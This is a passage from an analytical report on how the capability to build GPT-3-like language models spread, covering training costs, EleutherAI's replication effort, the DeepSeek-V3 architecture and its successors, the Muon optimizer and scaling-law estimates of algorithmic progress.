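Most of the sevenfold fall in the cost of the final run came from better hardware. OpenAI had used Nvidia's V100 chips, and Meta used the newer A100, which is up to six times as efficient and cost about the same to rent in 2022.

How much a team must spend also depends on its skill. Cottier expressed this in a simple model:

budget = Q × c × K × D / U

Here Q is the compute for the final run, and c is the rental price per operation when the chips run at full speed. K is the project's total compute divided by that of the final run, so it rises with every failed attempt. D is the fraction of the rental price that the team pays, and U is the fraction of the chips' theoretical speed that the team achieves.

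Q × c comes to about $820,000 for GPT-3's compute on A100 chips. A team that owns its hardware (D = 0.3), reaches half the theoretical speed (U = 0.5) and uses as much compute on experiments as on the final run (K = 2) needs about $1 million. Google, with PaLM, was the only developer Cottier knew of that had reached that speed. A less experienced team might rent its chips at a discount (D = 0.63), reach 30% of the theoretical speed (U = 0.3) and use five times the final run's compute in total (K = 5), which would require about $8.6 million. Cottier thought that four people with two years' combined experience of training models with billions of parameters could manage this if someone funded them.

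He was 85% confident that everyone known to have built a GPT-3-like model by then was either a company that focused on machine learning and had more than $10 million in capital, or a partnership that included such a company.

### PanGu-alpha and GPT-NeoX

Two other projects tried to build models of this kind and fell short. PanGu-alpha was a Chinese model with about 200 billion parameters, built by Huawei, Recurrent AI, Peking University and the state-sponsored Peng Cheng Laboratory. It was larger than GPT-3, but it was trained on only about 40 billion tokens, and its training compute was about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, a sixth of GPT-3's.

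The Chinchilla formula predicts a loss of about 2.19 for PanGu-alpha. It predicts a loss of about 2.09 for a model with only 13 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, which would need less than half the compute. The formula is based on DeepMind's own training data, so it is only a rough guide to a Chinese model, but its prediction is consistent with the figures from Wu and colleagues, who reported a final training loss of 2.49 for PanGu-alpha and 1.64 for Yuan 1.0. Cottier considered it about equally likely that the developers had run out of time, run out of money or met a technical problem they couldn't solve.

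EleutherAI, a collective of mostly part-time volunteers, built GPT-NeoX. Sid Black, its main contributor, told Cottier that replicating GPT-3 had been the group's founding goal. EleutherAI first used processors that Google lent to researchers, but these were not enough. CoreWeave, a new cloud computing company, then provided chips for free in return for having its hardware tested and learning what customers would need to train large models. The group began writing its code in December 2020 and finished training the 20-billion-parameter model in January 2022.

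Cottier attributes the shortfall to limited access to chips, which were scarce at the time, and CoreWeave could not afford to provide more. Black estimated a 40–50% chance that the team had the necessary skill and lacked only the compute. Cottier thought this was overconfident because a larger run would have brought problems the team had never faced, but he still gave the team a greater than 20% chance of succeeding.

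Two months after the training run ended, the Chinchilla study showed that a model with 20 billion parameters was more than large enough to match GPT-3 if trained on enough text. Cottier judged in 2022 that a group like EleutherAI could now match GPT-3 if it collected a large enough dataset.

### The diffusion cascade

EleutherAI got as far as it did because it took its hyperparameters from the GPT-3 paper and built on software from Nvidia and Microsoft. Much larger companies then used EleutherAI's dataset to train their own models. Cottier calls this process a diffusion cascade.

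He scored four kinds of artifact from 1 to 5 for how much they had accelerated diffusion, and estimated some of the effects in time:

| Artifact | Score | Examples | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software tools | 5 | Megatron-LM, DeepSpeed | Public code for GPT-3 would have saved EleutherAI two months (90% interval 1–6 months) and Meta two weeks (1–6 weeks) |
| Details in research papers | 4 | GPT-3's hyperparameters | Reusing them saved EleutherAI two weeks (0–6 weeks) |
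| Smaller models | 3 | GPT-2 | None given |
| Datasets | 3 | The Pile | A lack of large datasets and processing code delayed EleutherAI by four weeks (1–10 weeks) |

The figures are guesses, and Cottier was not entirely consistent about them. In his summary he put the saving from GPT-3's hyperparameters at one month instead of two weeks.

#### Software

Software scores highest because a model of this size does not fit on one chip. Smith and colleagues calculate that training takes 20 bytes of memory per parameter to hold the weight, its correction, and the optimizer's records. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters would need 3.5 terabytes, or the memory of at least 44 of the largest A100 chips, not counting intermediate results.

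Developers therefore have to divide the work, and a poor division leaves most of the chips waiting for data. Megatron-LM can split each layer across several chips that calculate parts of it at the same time. Developers can also assign different layers to different groups of chips, with each group passing its results to the next, and run several copies of the model on different batches of text. For Megatron-Turing NLG, Smith and colleagues split each layer across eight chips and the stack of layers into 35 stages, so one copy of the model occupied 280 chips.

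OpenAI did not release the software it had used to do this. Nvidia had published Megatron-LM in September 2019 as the code for a model based on GPT-2, and in 2021 its researchers explained how to combine different ways of splitting a model across thousands of chips. AI21 Labs, Naver, EleutherAI, Meta and BigScience all built on Megatron-LM, and most of them also used Microsoft's DeepSpeed. Nvidia had a commercial reason to give the code away, since it helped people train models on Nvidia's chips, but the company did not release the weights of its own model.

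Black found the tools frustrating and slow to extend, though he was glad to have Megatron-LM, which he called "really fast".

#### Published settings and data

The GPT-3 paper lists the learning rates for eight model sizes. Smith and colleagues plotted these rates against model size and extended the trend to choose a rate for a model with 530 billion parameters. Kim and colleagues chose the dimensions of their mid-sized Korean models by interpolating between those of two OpenAI models. A wrong guess can ruin an expensive training run, so a table of settings that worked is valuable even to a company with plenty of engineers. Cottier estimated that the table would save about $440,000 in compute for a project like OPT-175B.

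EleutherAI's volunteers made The Pile, a large collection of English text, without any funding. Removing duplicates alone took several days. Meta later used part of it to train OPT-175B. Microsoft and Nvidia took 11 of the 15 datasets for Megatron-Turing NLG from The Pile, and these supplied about 61% of its training text. They also adapted EleutherAI's testing software to evaluate the model. Artifacts in a cascade can thus pass from a small group to the largest companies, as well as from large companies to small groups.

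A cascade mostly saves engineering time, but a team still has to pay for the training run. The published artifacts also made little difference to DeepMind and Google, which had their own software, data and engineers.

### What helped and what hindered

Cottier ranked two main obstacles to building a GPT-3-like model:

1. **Compute.** On average it made up 87% of the combined cost of compute and salaries (90% interval 64–98%). Raw training data was cheap by comparison, at about $660,000 for a dataset like GPT-3's.
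2. **Expertise.** A team needed people who could train a model across many machines and work out what had gone wrong when a run failed. Only teams of ten or more had succeeded, with the possible exception of BigScience, which drew on a large pool of volunteers.

Salaries understate the second obstacle, as Cottier acknowledges, because a team may be unable to find such people at any ordinary wage.

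He also ranked three factors that made success easier or more likely:

1. **Publicity about GPT-3.**
2. **Sponsorship of compute.** Besides CoreWeave's gift to EleutherAI, French research agencies gave BigScience about €3 million in computing time for BLOOM, and Peng Cheng Laboratory supported Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan.
3. **Open-source software for training large models.**

The importance of sponsorship is the easiest to check, because neither EleutherAI nor BigScience could have paid for its own training. But in the West, sponsorship had only helped smaller groups approach what OpenAI had done in 2020.

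The evidence that publicity mattered is less direct. OpenAI deliberately made the GPT-3 paper unexciting, and few people searched for the model in the first six weeks. Interest rose sharply in mid-July 2020, when early users of OpenAI's paid service began posting examples on Twitter of GPT-3 writing computer code. As a share of all searches, interest was highest in China, followed by South Korea, and developers in those countries, Naver and the makers of PanGu-alpha, were among the first to announce models of similar size. This suggests that the publicity may have influenced the two projects, but does not show that it did.

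Cottier was very uncertain whether the GPT-3 paper had changed the plans of the leading laboratories. His estimate that GPT-3 advanced work at DeepMind and Google by six months covers everything they learned about the model, including any inside knowledge from before the paper came out. He was more confident about what the two companies learned from GPT-3. They already had the chips, data and engineers, but they had not known that a much larger language model would be worth the money.

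## What later models keep and what they change

Cottier got little information from developers about why they modified GPT-3's design. Several developers of recent open-weight models explain their design choices in technical reports and cite the work they built on. These reports let readers trace the DeepSeek-V3 architecture and the Muon optimizer from one developer to the next.

### The design of DeepSeek-V3

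DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. With 37 billion parameters active per token, training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, ten times GPT-3's total. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2.8 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800 chips, which would cost $5.6 million at $2 an hour, not counting earlier research and trial runs.

V3 was itself a modified successor. Its two main components, multi-head latent attention and a particular kind of expert layer, came from DeepSeek-V2.

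Latent attention reduces the memory that long texts require. In an ordinary transformer, each layer has many attention heads, and each head computes a query, a key and a value for every token. The head compares the current token's query with the keys of earlier tokens and passes on more of a token's value when the match is closer. While generating text, the model keeps all the earlier keys and values in memory to avoid recomputing them. V3 has 128 heads, with 128 numbers in each value and in the main part of each key, so ordinary attention would store about 32,768 numbers per token in every layer.

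V3 stores a compressed version instead. One learned matrix shrinks the token's list of numbers, h, to a much shorter list, c. Two others reconstruct the keys and values from it:

c = W_D h, k = W_K c, v = W_V c

For each token, the model stores only c, which has 512 numbers, and a 64-number key that encodes the token's position. These 576 numbers are less than 2% of what ordinary attention would store.

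Of the nine experts that V3 uses for each token, one is a shared expert that processes every token. The router scores the 256 others and picks the best eight. If u is the list of numbers entering the layer, the output is

u + S(u) + g₁E₁(u) + … + g₈E₈(u)

where S is the shared expert, E₁ to E₈ are the chosen ones, and the weights g₁ to g₈ are proportional to their scores.

If a router keeps choosing the same few experts, the others are poorly trained and the chips that hold them sit idle. Developers had usually added a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead adds a bias to each expert's score. The bias affects which experts the router picks but not how much their outputs count. After every training step, DeepSeek lowers the bias for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones.

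DeepSeek also trained V3 to predict the next two tokens instead of only the next one. This multi-token prediction improved its benchmark scores. It can also speed up generation, because the model can draft extra tokens and then check them together.

### Four successors

| Model | Released | Parameters (active) | Kept from DeepSeek-V3 | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI, China) | July 2025 | 1.04 trillion (32.6 billion) | Latent attention; eight chosen experts and a shared one per token | 384 experts instead of 256; 64 heads instead of 128; Muon optimizer |
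| Mistral Large 3 (Mistral, France) | December 2025 | 675 billion (41 billion) | Latent attention; small experts plus a shared one | Half as many experts, each twice as large; image input |
| GLM-5 (Zhipu AI, China) | February 2026 | 744 billion (40 billion) | Latent attention; 256 experts; multi-token prediction | DeepSeek Sparse Attention; fewer, wider heads; Muon optimizer |
| Hy4 (Tencent, China) | November 2026 | 770 billion (49 billion) | Compressed keys and values; 256 experts plus a shared one; multi-token prediction | Gated sparse attention; 64 heads; four parallel streams between layers |

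The details for Hy4 come from the preview Tencent released in August 2026, which has the same total and active parameter counts as the November model.

Kimi K2 is as clear a case of incremental research as J1-Jumbo. In its announcement, the Kimi team describes K2 as a larger version of its Moonlight model, whose architecture is similar to DeepSeek-V3's, and lists the changes.

#### The number of experts

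K2 uses eight of its 384 experts per token, or one in 48, while V3 uses one in 32. Moonshot made the change because adding experts lowered the loss when compute was held fixed. *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), a set of reading notes, calls this a "sparsity scaling law". In Moonshot's experiments, a model with V3's ratio needed 15% more compute than one with K2's to reach the same loss. The added experts take up more memory. K2 has 54% more parameters to store than V3, according to PyImageSearch, a tutorial site, although it uses 13% fewer for each token.

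Raschka compared the architectures and found Mistral Large 3 almost identical to DeepSeek-V3, except that it has fewer, larger experts and can read images. He thinks Mistral trained it from scratch, since it has Mistral's own tokenizer. Mistral didn't explain in its announcement why it changed the experts. It may have done so because chips often handle a few large calculations more efficiently than many small ones.

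#### The number of attention heads

DeepSeek gave V3 about twice as many attention heads as layers to make good use of its chips' memory bandwidth. When Moonshot tested doubling the number of heads, the loss fell by only 0.5% to 1.2%, and K2 would have needed 83% more computation to process a text of 128,000 tokens with 128 heads than with 64. Moonshot was designing K2 for agents, which often work through long texts, so it chose 64.

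Other developers then adopted Moonshot's change to DeepSeek's design. The *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model with 519 billion parameters that combines DeepSeek's latent attention with 64 heads, a number its developers chose partly because of Moonshot's findings. They kept 64 heads in a larger model seven months later, as the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) explains.

Zhipu had a different reason to reduce the number of heads. *GLM-5* (2026) argues that DeepSeek chose V3's head count to suit the H800 and that this count is wrong for other hardware. Zhipu wanted GLM-5 to run on seven Chinese chip platforms. Starting from their own trial version, its researchers cut the number of heads by a third and widened each head from 192 numbers to 256. This reduced the compute needed for generation while leaving the parameter count and training compute unchanged, and benchmark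 scores stayed about the same.

#### Attention over long texts

Latent attention saves memory, but each new token still has to be compared with every earlier one. DeepSeek addressed this in an experimental version of V3.2 in September 2025. Its method, DeepSeek Sparse Attention, adds a small component called an indexer, which scores all the earlier tokens using little compute. The main attention step then processes only the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens.

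Zhipu adopted the method in GLM-5 five months later, and estimates that it cuts attention computation on long texts by a factor of 1.5 to 2. Its researchers had also tried other ways to save computation on a model with 9 billion parameters, keeping full attention in half the layers. On RULER, a test of finding and using information in long texts, the original model scored 75.3% at 128,000 tokens. Limiting every second layer to nearby tokens reduced this to 44.9%, even after further training. The best of the alternatives scored 69.6%.

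With DeepSeek's method, another Zhipu model, GLM-4.7-Flash, lost only 0.35 points from a baseline of 79.2%. The two experiments used different models and amounts of training, so they aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large. Zhipu's description of the method as "lossless by construction" is too strong. When Zhipu applied the method to GLM-5's base model, the score rose from 79.7% to 86.0% on one long-text question-answering test but fell from 66.3% to 63.0% on another.

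DeepSeek used 943.7 billion training tokens to adapt its model to sparse attention. Zhipu used about 23 billion, most of them after a short warm-up for the indexer, and found that this was enough to match the original model's performance overall. Later developers can sometimes adopt a method with far less training than its inventor used.

Zhipu later modified the method in GLM-5.2, where four successive layers share one indexer, according to a note in *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026). Tencent's Hy4 also reuses the indexer's choices across layers and adds a gate to the attention step. Tencent's *Hy4 preview* model card credits DeepSeek and GLM as inspirations for the architecture.

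Tencent's main chatbot, Yuanbao, ran primarily on DeepSeek's model until April 2026, when Tencent switched the chatbot to its own Hy3 preview, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (April 24)* (2026).

#### Connections between layers

Hy4 also has a new version of the residual connection. In an ordinary transformer, each layer adds its output to a running list of numbers that passes through the whole model. Hyper-connections, which other researchers proposed before DeepSeek took them up, widen this list into several parallel streams. If X holds the streams and F is the layer, then

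new X = BX + C F(AX)

where A combines the streams into the layer's input, C distributes its output among them, and B mixes the streams with one another.

DeepSeek found that this often made training unstable when it stacked many layers. To fix this, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) requires the entries of B to be non-negative and every row and column to sum to 1, which prevents the mixing step from amplifying the streams. Tencent uses a variant called identity hyper-connections. On the model's discussion page, a user called gl12b noted that Tencent's card had cited a post on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, which argued that this variant works better than DeepSeek's. If so, Tencent drew on a public critique of DeepSeek's method as well as the method itself. Tencent's card reports no ablation (an experiment that removes or replaces one component to measure its effect), so the benefit to Hy4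 is unknown.

#### DeepSeek's own successor

DeepSeek announced DeepSeek-V4 in April 2026, before Tencent released Hy4. V4 keeps V3's multi-token prediction and, with minor adjustments, its expert layers, but it replaces latent attention with two new mechanisms. One merges the stored keys and values of every few tokens into a single entry, then applies sparse attention to the merged entries. The other merges many more tokens at a time and applies attention to all the merged entries. On a text of one million tokens, the larger V4 model needs 27% as much computation per token as V3.2 and 10% as much memory for stored keys and values.

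Moonshot also changed its attention mechanism. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a 2.8-trillion-parameter model with new attention and residual mechanisms, and reports that these and other changes made scaling about 2.5 times as efficient as in K2. Tencent's Hy4 still used a form of attention that DeepSeek had replaced more than six months earlier.

### Results at release

All four successors were competitive when they appeared, although their developers emphasized different tests:

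- **DeepSeek-V3** scored 59.1% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. DeepSeek judged it comparable to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.
- **Kimi K2** scored 75.1% on GPQA and 65.8% on SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real software faults.
- **Mistral Large 3** entered LMArena, a site where people vote between anonymous answers, in second place among open models without extended reasoning.
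- **GLM-5** scored 50 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests. Its predecessor GLM-4.7 had scored 42, and no open-weight model had reached 50 before.
- **Hy4** scored 92.3% on GPQA in its preview version, with extended reasoning.

Tencent also ran a blind comparison in which 163 of its own experts rated answers to 203 engineering tasks. The Hy4 preview won 46.8% of the comparisons with GLM-5.3 and lost 40.4%, or about 95 wins to 82. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size, so the result supports calling the models comparable but not calling Hy4 better. For the November version, Tencent reported that 213 finance professionals gave Hy4 an average rating of 3.04, compared with 2.97 for a small DeepSeek-V4.1 model and 2.68 for both Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3.

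Architecture explains only part of the improvement since DeepSeek-V3. GLM-5 was trained on 28.5 trillion tokens, which implies about twice V3's training compute. K2 used about 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly less than V3, so extra pretraining compute cannot explain its higher GPQA score. But Moonshot also changed K2's training data, optimizer and later stages of training, and we can't tell from the scores how much each change contributed.

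### How Muon works

GPT-3's optimizer, Adam, adjusts each weight according to the recent history of that weight alone. Most later developers used a close variant, AdamW. Muon instead treats each matrix of weights as a unit. At every training step it does three things:

1. **Update the momentum matrix.** The gradient G is a matrix that gives the effect of a small change in each weight on the model's error. Muon adds it to a fading total of earlier gradients, M = μM_old + G, where μ is slightly less than 1.
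2. **Orthogonalize it.** Muon turns the momentum matrix into a matrix O that has nearly the same strength in every direction.
3. **Update the weights.** Muon subtracts O, multiplied by the learning rate, from the weights.

Muon's unusual step is orthogonalizing the momentum matrix, which keeps the matrix's directions but makes its singular values roughly equal. Singular values measure how much a matrix stretches different directions. A momentum matrix typically has a few large ones and many small ones, so using it directly would mostly change the weights in a few dominant directions. Making the values roughly equal gives weaker patterns in the data more influence. In symbols, Muon replaces M = UΣVᵀ with approximately UVᵀ, where Σ holds the singular values.

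Calculating U and V directly would be slow. Muon uses the Newton-Schulz method, which needs only matrix multiplication, an operation that AI chips do very quickly. It first scales the matrix so that no singular value exceeds 1, and then repeats

X ← aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X

with a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315. Each round changes every singular value s to as + bs³ + cs⁵ and leaves the directions alone. Muon's inventors used five rounds, while DeepSeek-V4 uses ten, the last two with different coefficients. For two sample values, the formula gives:

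| Singular value at the start | After the original five rounds | After DeepSeek-V4's ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.71 | 1.00 |

The larger value starts at nine times the smaller. After five rounds the two are almost equal, though neither is exactly 1. The original coefficients raise small values quickly but then make them fluctuate around 1. DeepSeek's final two rounds, with coefficients of 2, −1.5 and 0.5, remove the fluctuation.

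Muon works only on matrices. Developers who adopt it still use AdamW for parameters that form a single list, and usually for the matrices that turn tokens into numbers and back.

### From a speed contest to DeepSeek-V4

Keller Jordan devised the optimizer Muon in October 2024 for an online contest in which hobbyists try to train a small model to GPT-2's level as fast as possible. *Muon* (Jordan, Jin and colleagues, 2024) reports that the optimizer improved the contest record by a factor of 1.35. The contest model had only 124 million parameters, so it was unclear whether the method would work on much larger models.

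| Public date | Model or study | Months since previous step | Problem | Solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Jordan's contest entry | – | Slow training with AdamW | Orthogonalized updates |
| February 2025 | Moonshot's scaling study | 4 | Growing weights; updates of uneven size | Weight decay; rescaled updates |
| July 2025 | Kimi K2 | 5 | Exploding attention scores | QK-clip |
| August 2025 | GLM-4.5 | 1 | Unstable attention scores | Normalized queries and keys |
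| February 2026 | GLM-5 | 6 | Weaker results with latent attention | Muon Split |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek-V4 | 2 | Imprecise orthogonalization | Ten rounds instead of five |

Muon went from Jordan's contest entry to a 1.6-trillion-parameter model in 18 months. The intervals between adoptions are only approximate, because developers choose an optimizer months before they publish a model. GLM-4.5 appeared so soon after K2 that Zhipu had almost certainly chosen Muon before it could read about K2. Zhipu more likely got the idea from Moonshot's February study.

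#### Scaling it up

*Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu et al., 2025) made two changes to the algorithm. One was to add weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, because the weights kept growing in longer training runs.

They also corrected the size of the updates. The typical entry of an orthogonalized matrix with n rows and m columns is about 1/√max(n, m). For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, that is 1/64. If either dimension is 16,384, it is only 1/128, so larger matrices receive smaller updates. Moonshot multiplies each update by 0.2√max(n, m), which brings the typical entry to 0.2 for every matrix, about the size of an AdamW update. The full weight update becomes

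W = (1 − ηλ)W_old − η × 0.2√max(n, m) × O

where η is the learning rate and λ sets the strength of the weight decay. Developers can therefore keep the learning rates they have already tuned for AdamW.

Moonshot AI estimated that Muon needed about half as much training compute as AdamW, a compute multiplier of roughly 2, though the gains have been smaller in comparisons with more carefully tuned versions of AdamW. Moonshot used Muon to train Moonlight, a 16-billion-parameter model, on 5.7 trillion tokens. It also released the model and the code for running Muon across many chips. PyTorch, a software library many AI developers use, now includes Muon and offers both Jordan's and Moonshot's ways of scaling the updates.

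#### Controlling the attention scores

Moonshot ran into a new problem while preparing to train K2. Attention scores, which an attention head computes by multiplying queries and keys, sometimes grew without limit and destabilized training. This happened more often with Muon than with AdamW. In a trial model with 9 billion active parameters, the largest scores passed 1,000.

A common remedy for overly large attention scores is to normalize each query and key to a standard size before multiplying them. That does not suit latent attention, which avoids reconstructing the full keys when it generates text. Moonshot instead invented QK-clip, which shrinks the weights that produce a head's queries and keys if the head's largest score exceeds 100. For a score of 400, it would halve both, bringing the score down to 100. Moonshot then trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without a spike in the loss.

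Zhipu could use normalization in GLM-4.5 because that model used a more conventional form of attention, in which groups of heads share keys and values. When Zhipu adopted DeepSeek's latent attention for GLM-5, Muon caused a different problem. Trial models with latent attention did worse than models with the older design, scoring 33.5% instead of 38.5% on HumanEval, a programming test.

The researchers traced this to how they applied Muon. They had been orthogonalizing one large matrix that produced the queries for all the heads, and likewise for the keys and the values. Their solution, Muon Split, divides each of these matrices by head and orthogonalizes the pieces separately, so different heads can change by different amounts. HumanEval rose to 36.7%, and a test of difficult reasoning rose from 48.9% to 51.8%, compared with 53.3% for the older design. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics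 problems, the score fell from 46.2% to 45.0%. Zhipu concluded that latent attention now matched the older design, which somewhat overstates the results on these three tests. But Muon Split also kept GLM-5's attention scores stable, so Zhipu did not need Moonshot's clipping method.

DeepSeek adopted Muon for faster convergence and greater stability, but it did not need QK-clip either. *DeepSeek-V4* attributes this to the model's new attention, which allows direct normalization of queries and stored entries. DeepSeek kept Moonshot's weight decay and update scaling, which let it reuse its AdamW settings.

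The changes developers had to make to Muon thus depended on which attention design they had borrowed or invented. A published method that works well in one model may need new research before it works in another.

#### Later adopters

By August 2026, QK-clip had also spread to another developer. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model whose developers combined QK-clip with their own way of dividing Muon's calculations among chips. They also moved Muon's records to the computer's main memory between training steps to free space on the chips.

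Researchers are still finding side effects of Muon. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (October 2026) describes one that could not have arisen in Jordan's contest, because the model there had no experts. Orthogonalization also requires a lot of computation when matrices are large. *Gram Newton-Schulz* presents a faster way to do it, which could benefit any developer already using Muon.

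### What closed laboratories borrow

Outsiders can trace these two lineages only because the developers publish their designs and cite their sources. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not disclose the architectures or optimizers of their flagship models, so outsiders cannot tell whether those companies use latent attention or Muon, whether they learned of them from the open literature, or whether they had something similar first. If one of them had developed its own version of Muon before Jordan did, his work would be a case of multiple discovery, and the method's history would begin before October 2024.

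Borrowing from closed companies is easier to see when they publish something. DeepSeek-V4 includes an "attention sink", which lets a head give almost no attention to any earlier token, and DeepSeek cites OpenAI's 2025 work as one source. Zhipu credits Anthropic's public documentation with introducing interleaved thinking, in which a model reasons before each use of a tool. Zhipu could learn what the feature did from the documentation, but had to work out for itself how to train a model to do it.

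## Why small changes leave models about equally capable

Moonshot, Mistral and Zhipu all changed DeepSeek-V3's design and still got competitive models, much as AI21 Labs had matched GPT-3 with fewer layers and a larger vocabulary. The main reason is that language models improve slowly as training compute grows. A better recipe has the same effect as extra compute, so a modest improvement adds little to what the model can do. Developers also discard changes that turn out badly, which makes small changes look safer than they are.

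### The scaling law

The Chinchilla study, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), describes the final loss of a training run as

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

This is the general form of the formula that Cottier applied to GPT-3, for a model with N parameters and D training tokens. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because nobody can be certain how a text will continue. The constants A and B set the scale of the losses from limited model size and limited training text, and the exponents a and b determine how quickly these losses shrink as N and D grow.

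Cottier used the constants from DeepMind's paper, which turned out to be inaccurate. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the training runs from one of the paper's figures. They found that DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early and that the paper had rounded the results too heavily. Their corrected formula is

L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

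With these constants, Cottier's calculation of how much compute OpenAI could have saved on GPT-3 gives a factor of about 1.6 instead of 3.

For GPT-3's training compute, the corrected formula predicts a minimum loss of 1.99, reached with about 53 billion parameters and 990 billion tokens. E makes up 91% of that loss. Better training can reduce only the remaining 0.175, and halving that part would take about 49 times as much compute.

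A compute multiplier of 2 lowers the loss as much as doubling the compute would. The table gives the predicted effect of several multipliers at two scales. The smaller scale, 10^20 FLOP, suits a model with roughly a billion parameters, a size researchers often use for experiments.

| Compute multiplier | Fall in loss at 10^20 FLOP | Fall in loss at GPT-3's compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.5% | 0.1% |
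| 1.4 | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 3.4% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 5.1% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 9.7% | 3.0% |

A small difference in loss can represent a large difference in compute. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) notes that a 2% change in loss can correspond to a 40% change in compute. At GPT-3's scale, the corrected formula implies that reducing loss by 2% would take more than four times the compute.

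The formula has no term for the number of layers or their width. J1-Jumbo had slightly more parameters than GPT-3 and the same number of training tokens, so its predicted loss is lower by less than 0.001. The comparison is rough because J1-Jumbo's larger vocabulary changes what counts as a token. A change in architecture could also alter the formula's constants, and only experiments can show by how much.

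The formula itself has held up fairly well. *Skaling* (2026) reports that it explains more than 99% of the variation in loss in several large sets of training runs. A version in which model size and data interact fits slightly better and extrapolates much better from sparse data.

### From loss to test scores

Loss matters to users only if it predicts how well a model does on tasks. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) examines this link in more than 6,000 checkpoints, copies of models saved during training. Models with the same training data and tokenizer had nearly the same curve relating training loss to test performance, even when one was a transformer and the other was Mamba, a quite different network. Changing the training data moved the curve much more. A follower that redesigns the architecture but trains on similar text should therefore get similar test results at a given loss.

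In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson estimated directly how scores rise with compute. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, most of them from a leaderboard for open-weight models. Their main test was MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exams, with scores adjusted so that random guessing earns zero. They then fitted the equation

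ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.789 log₁₀ C + period + developer + remainder

The left side is the log-odds of the score y, which is 0 when y is 50% and rises without limit as y approaches 100%. C is training compute. The period term captures progress that all developers shared, and the developer term captures how efficient each developer's models usually are. The remainder is specific to each model.

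Tenfold compute adds 0.789 to the log-odds. A twofold compute multiplier adds

0.789 × log₁₀ 2 = 0.789 × 0.301 ≈ 0.24

and raises a score of 50% to

1 / (1 + e^−0.24) ≈ 56%.

The effect was weaker for large models. When Mertens and colleagues looked only at the half of major developers' models with the most compute, the coefficient fell to 0.467.

| Compute multiplier | New score, starting from 50% (all models) | New score, starting from 50% (large models) |
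|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 51% | 50% |
| 1.4 | 53% | 52% |
| 2 | 56% | 54% |
| 3 | 59% | 56% |
| 10 | 69% | 61% |

A twofold multiplier would halve the compute cost of a training run, but a developer that spent as much as before would gain only about four to six points.

### Compute, developers and individual models

Across all 809 models, compute explained 32% of the variation in scores, differences between developers 14%, and shared progress about 7%. The other 47% was specific to individual models.

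Compute mattered most at the frontier, where it accounted for 80–90% of performance. The best model's score rose from 30.2% in the first period (Llama 2 70B) to 84.6% in the last (GPT-4.5). GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much training compute, though its compute figure is an outside estimate. The extra compute alone would have raised the log-odds of the score by 2.9, more than the actual rise of 2.5. Shared progress added 0.7 and OpenAI's advantage over Meta added 0.3. Differences in efficiency among each company's own models lowered it by 1.3, because GPT-4.5 was less efficient relative to OpenAI's other models than Llama 2 70B was relative to Meta's.

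Efficiency mattered more for smaller models. Google's Flan-UL2 scored 16.6% with about 10^23.1 FLOP, and Nvidia's Minitron 4B later scored 18.0% with 10^21.4. The compute that a major developer needed to reach 15% fell 50-fold between them, and the fall was about 8,000-fold with small developers included. However, Nvidia made Minitron 4B by shrinking a larger model and training the smaller one further on the larger one's outputs, and the 10^21.4 figure leaves out the compute used to train the larger model.

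Mertens and colleagues also converted the other terms into compute multipliers:

- **Shared progress:** 7.5 between the first and last periods, which were 2022–23 and 2024–25.
- **Developers:** up to 61 compared with small developers. Nvidia had the largest advantage, just ahead of Microsoft, and DeepSeek had the smallest of the major companies, at 2.3.
- **Models from the same developer:** 41 between the 90th and 10th percentiles of efficiency, after adjusting for release period.

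These multipliers are much less certain than the general pattern. To get the 7.5, the researchers divided the period effect by the compute coefficient and raised 10 to that power:

10^(0.692 / 0.789) ≈ 7.5

The same calculation gives 2.2 for major developers alone and 51 for the larger half of their models. In the full sample, all of the shared progress had also appeared by the middle period, which is hard to reconcile with steady improvement across the field.

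Another reason to doubt DeepSeek's low figure is that the dataset overstates DeepSeek-V3's compute about 18-fold, which makes DeepSeek look less efficient than it was. The dataset lists the model at 10^25.8 FLOP, calculated from all its parameters instead of only the active ones.

### Two large shifts and many small ones

If most changes to a recipe have little effect, something else must explain the large gains in efficiency over the past decade. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without particular innovations and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss.

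Most of the individual changes, such as newer activation functions and ways of encoding position, saved less than a factor of 2. Their benefits also overlapped. Combined, all the tested improvements over LSTMs, the networks that transformers replaced, gave a factor of 7.9, while multiplying their separate gains would give 21.7.

The switch from LSTMs to transformers had a larger effect because its benefit grew with scale. Transformers were about eight times as efficient as LSTMs at reaching a fairly high loss, and 29 times as efficient at reaching a lower one that took more compute. The researchers extrapolated this trend to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023. They also calculated how much Chinchilla's balance between model size and training text improved on the one Kaplan and colleagues had recommended.

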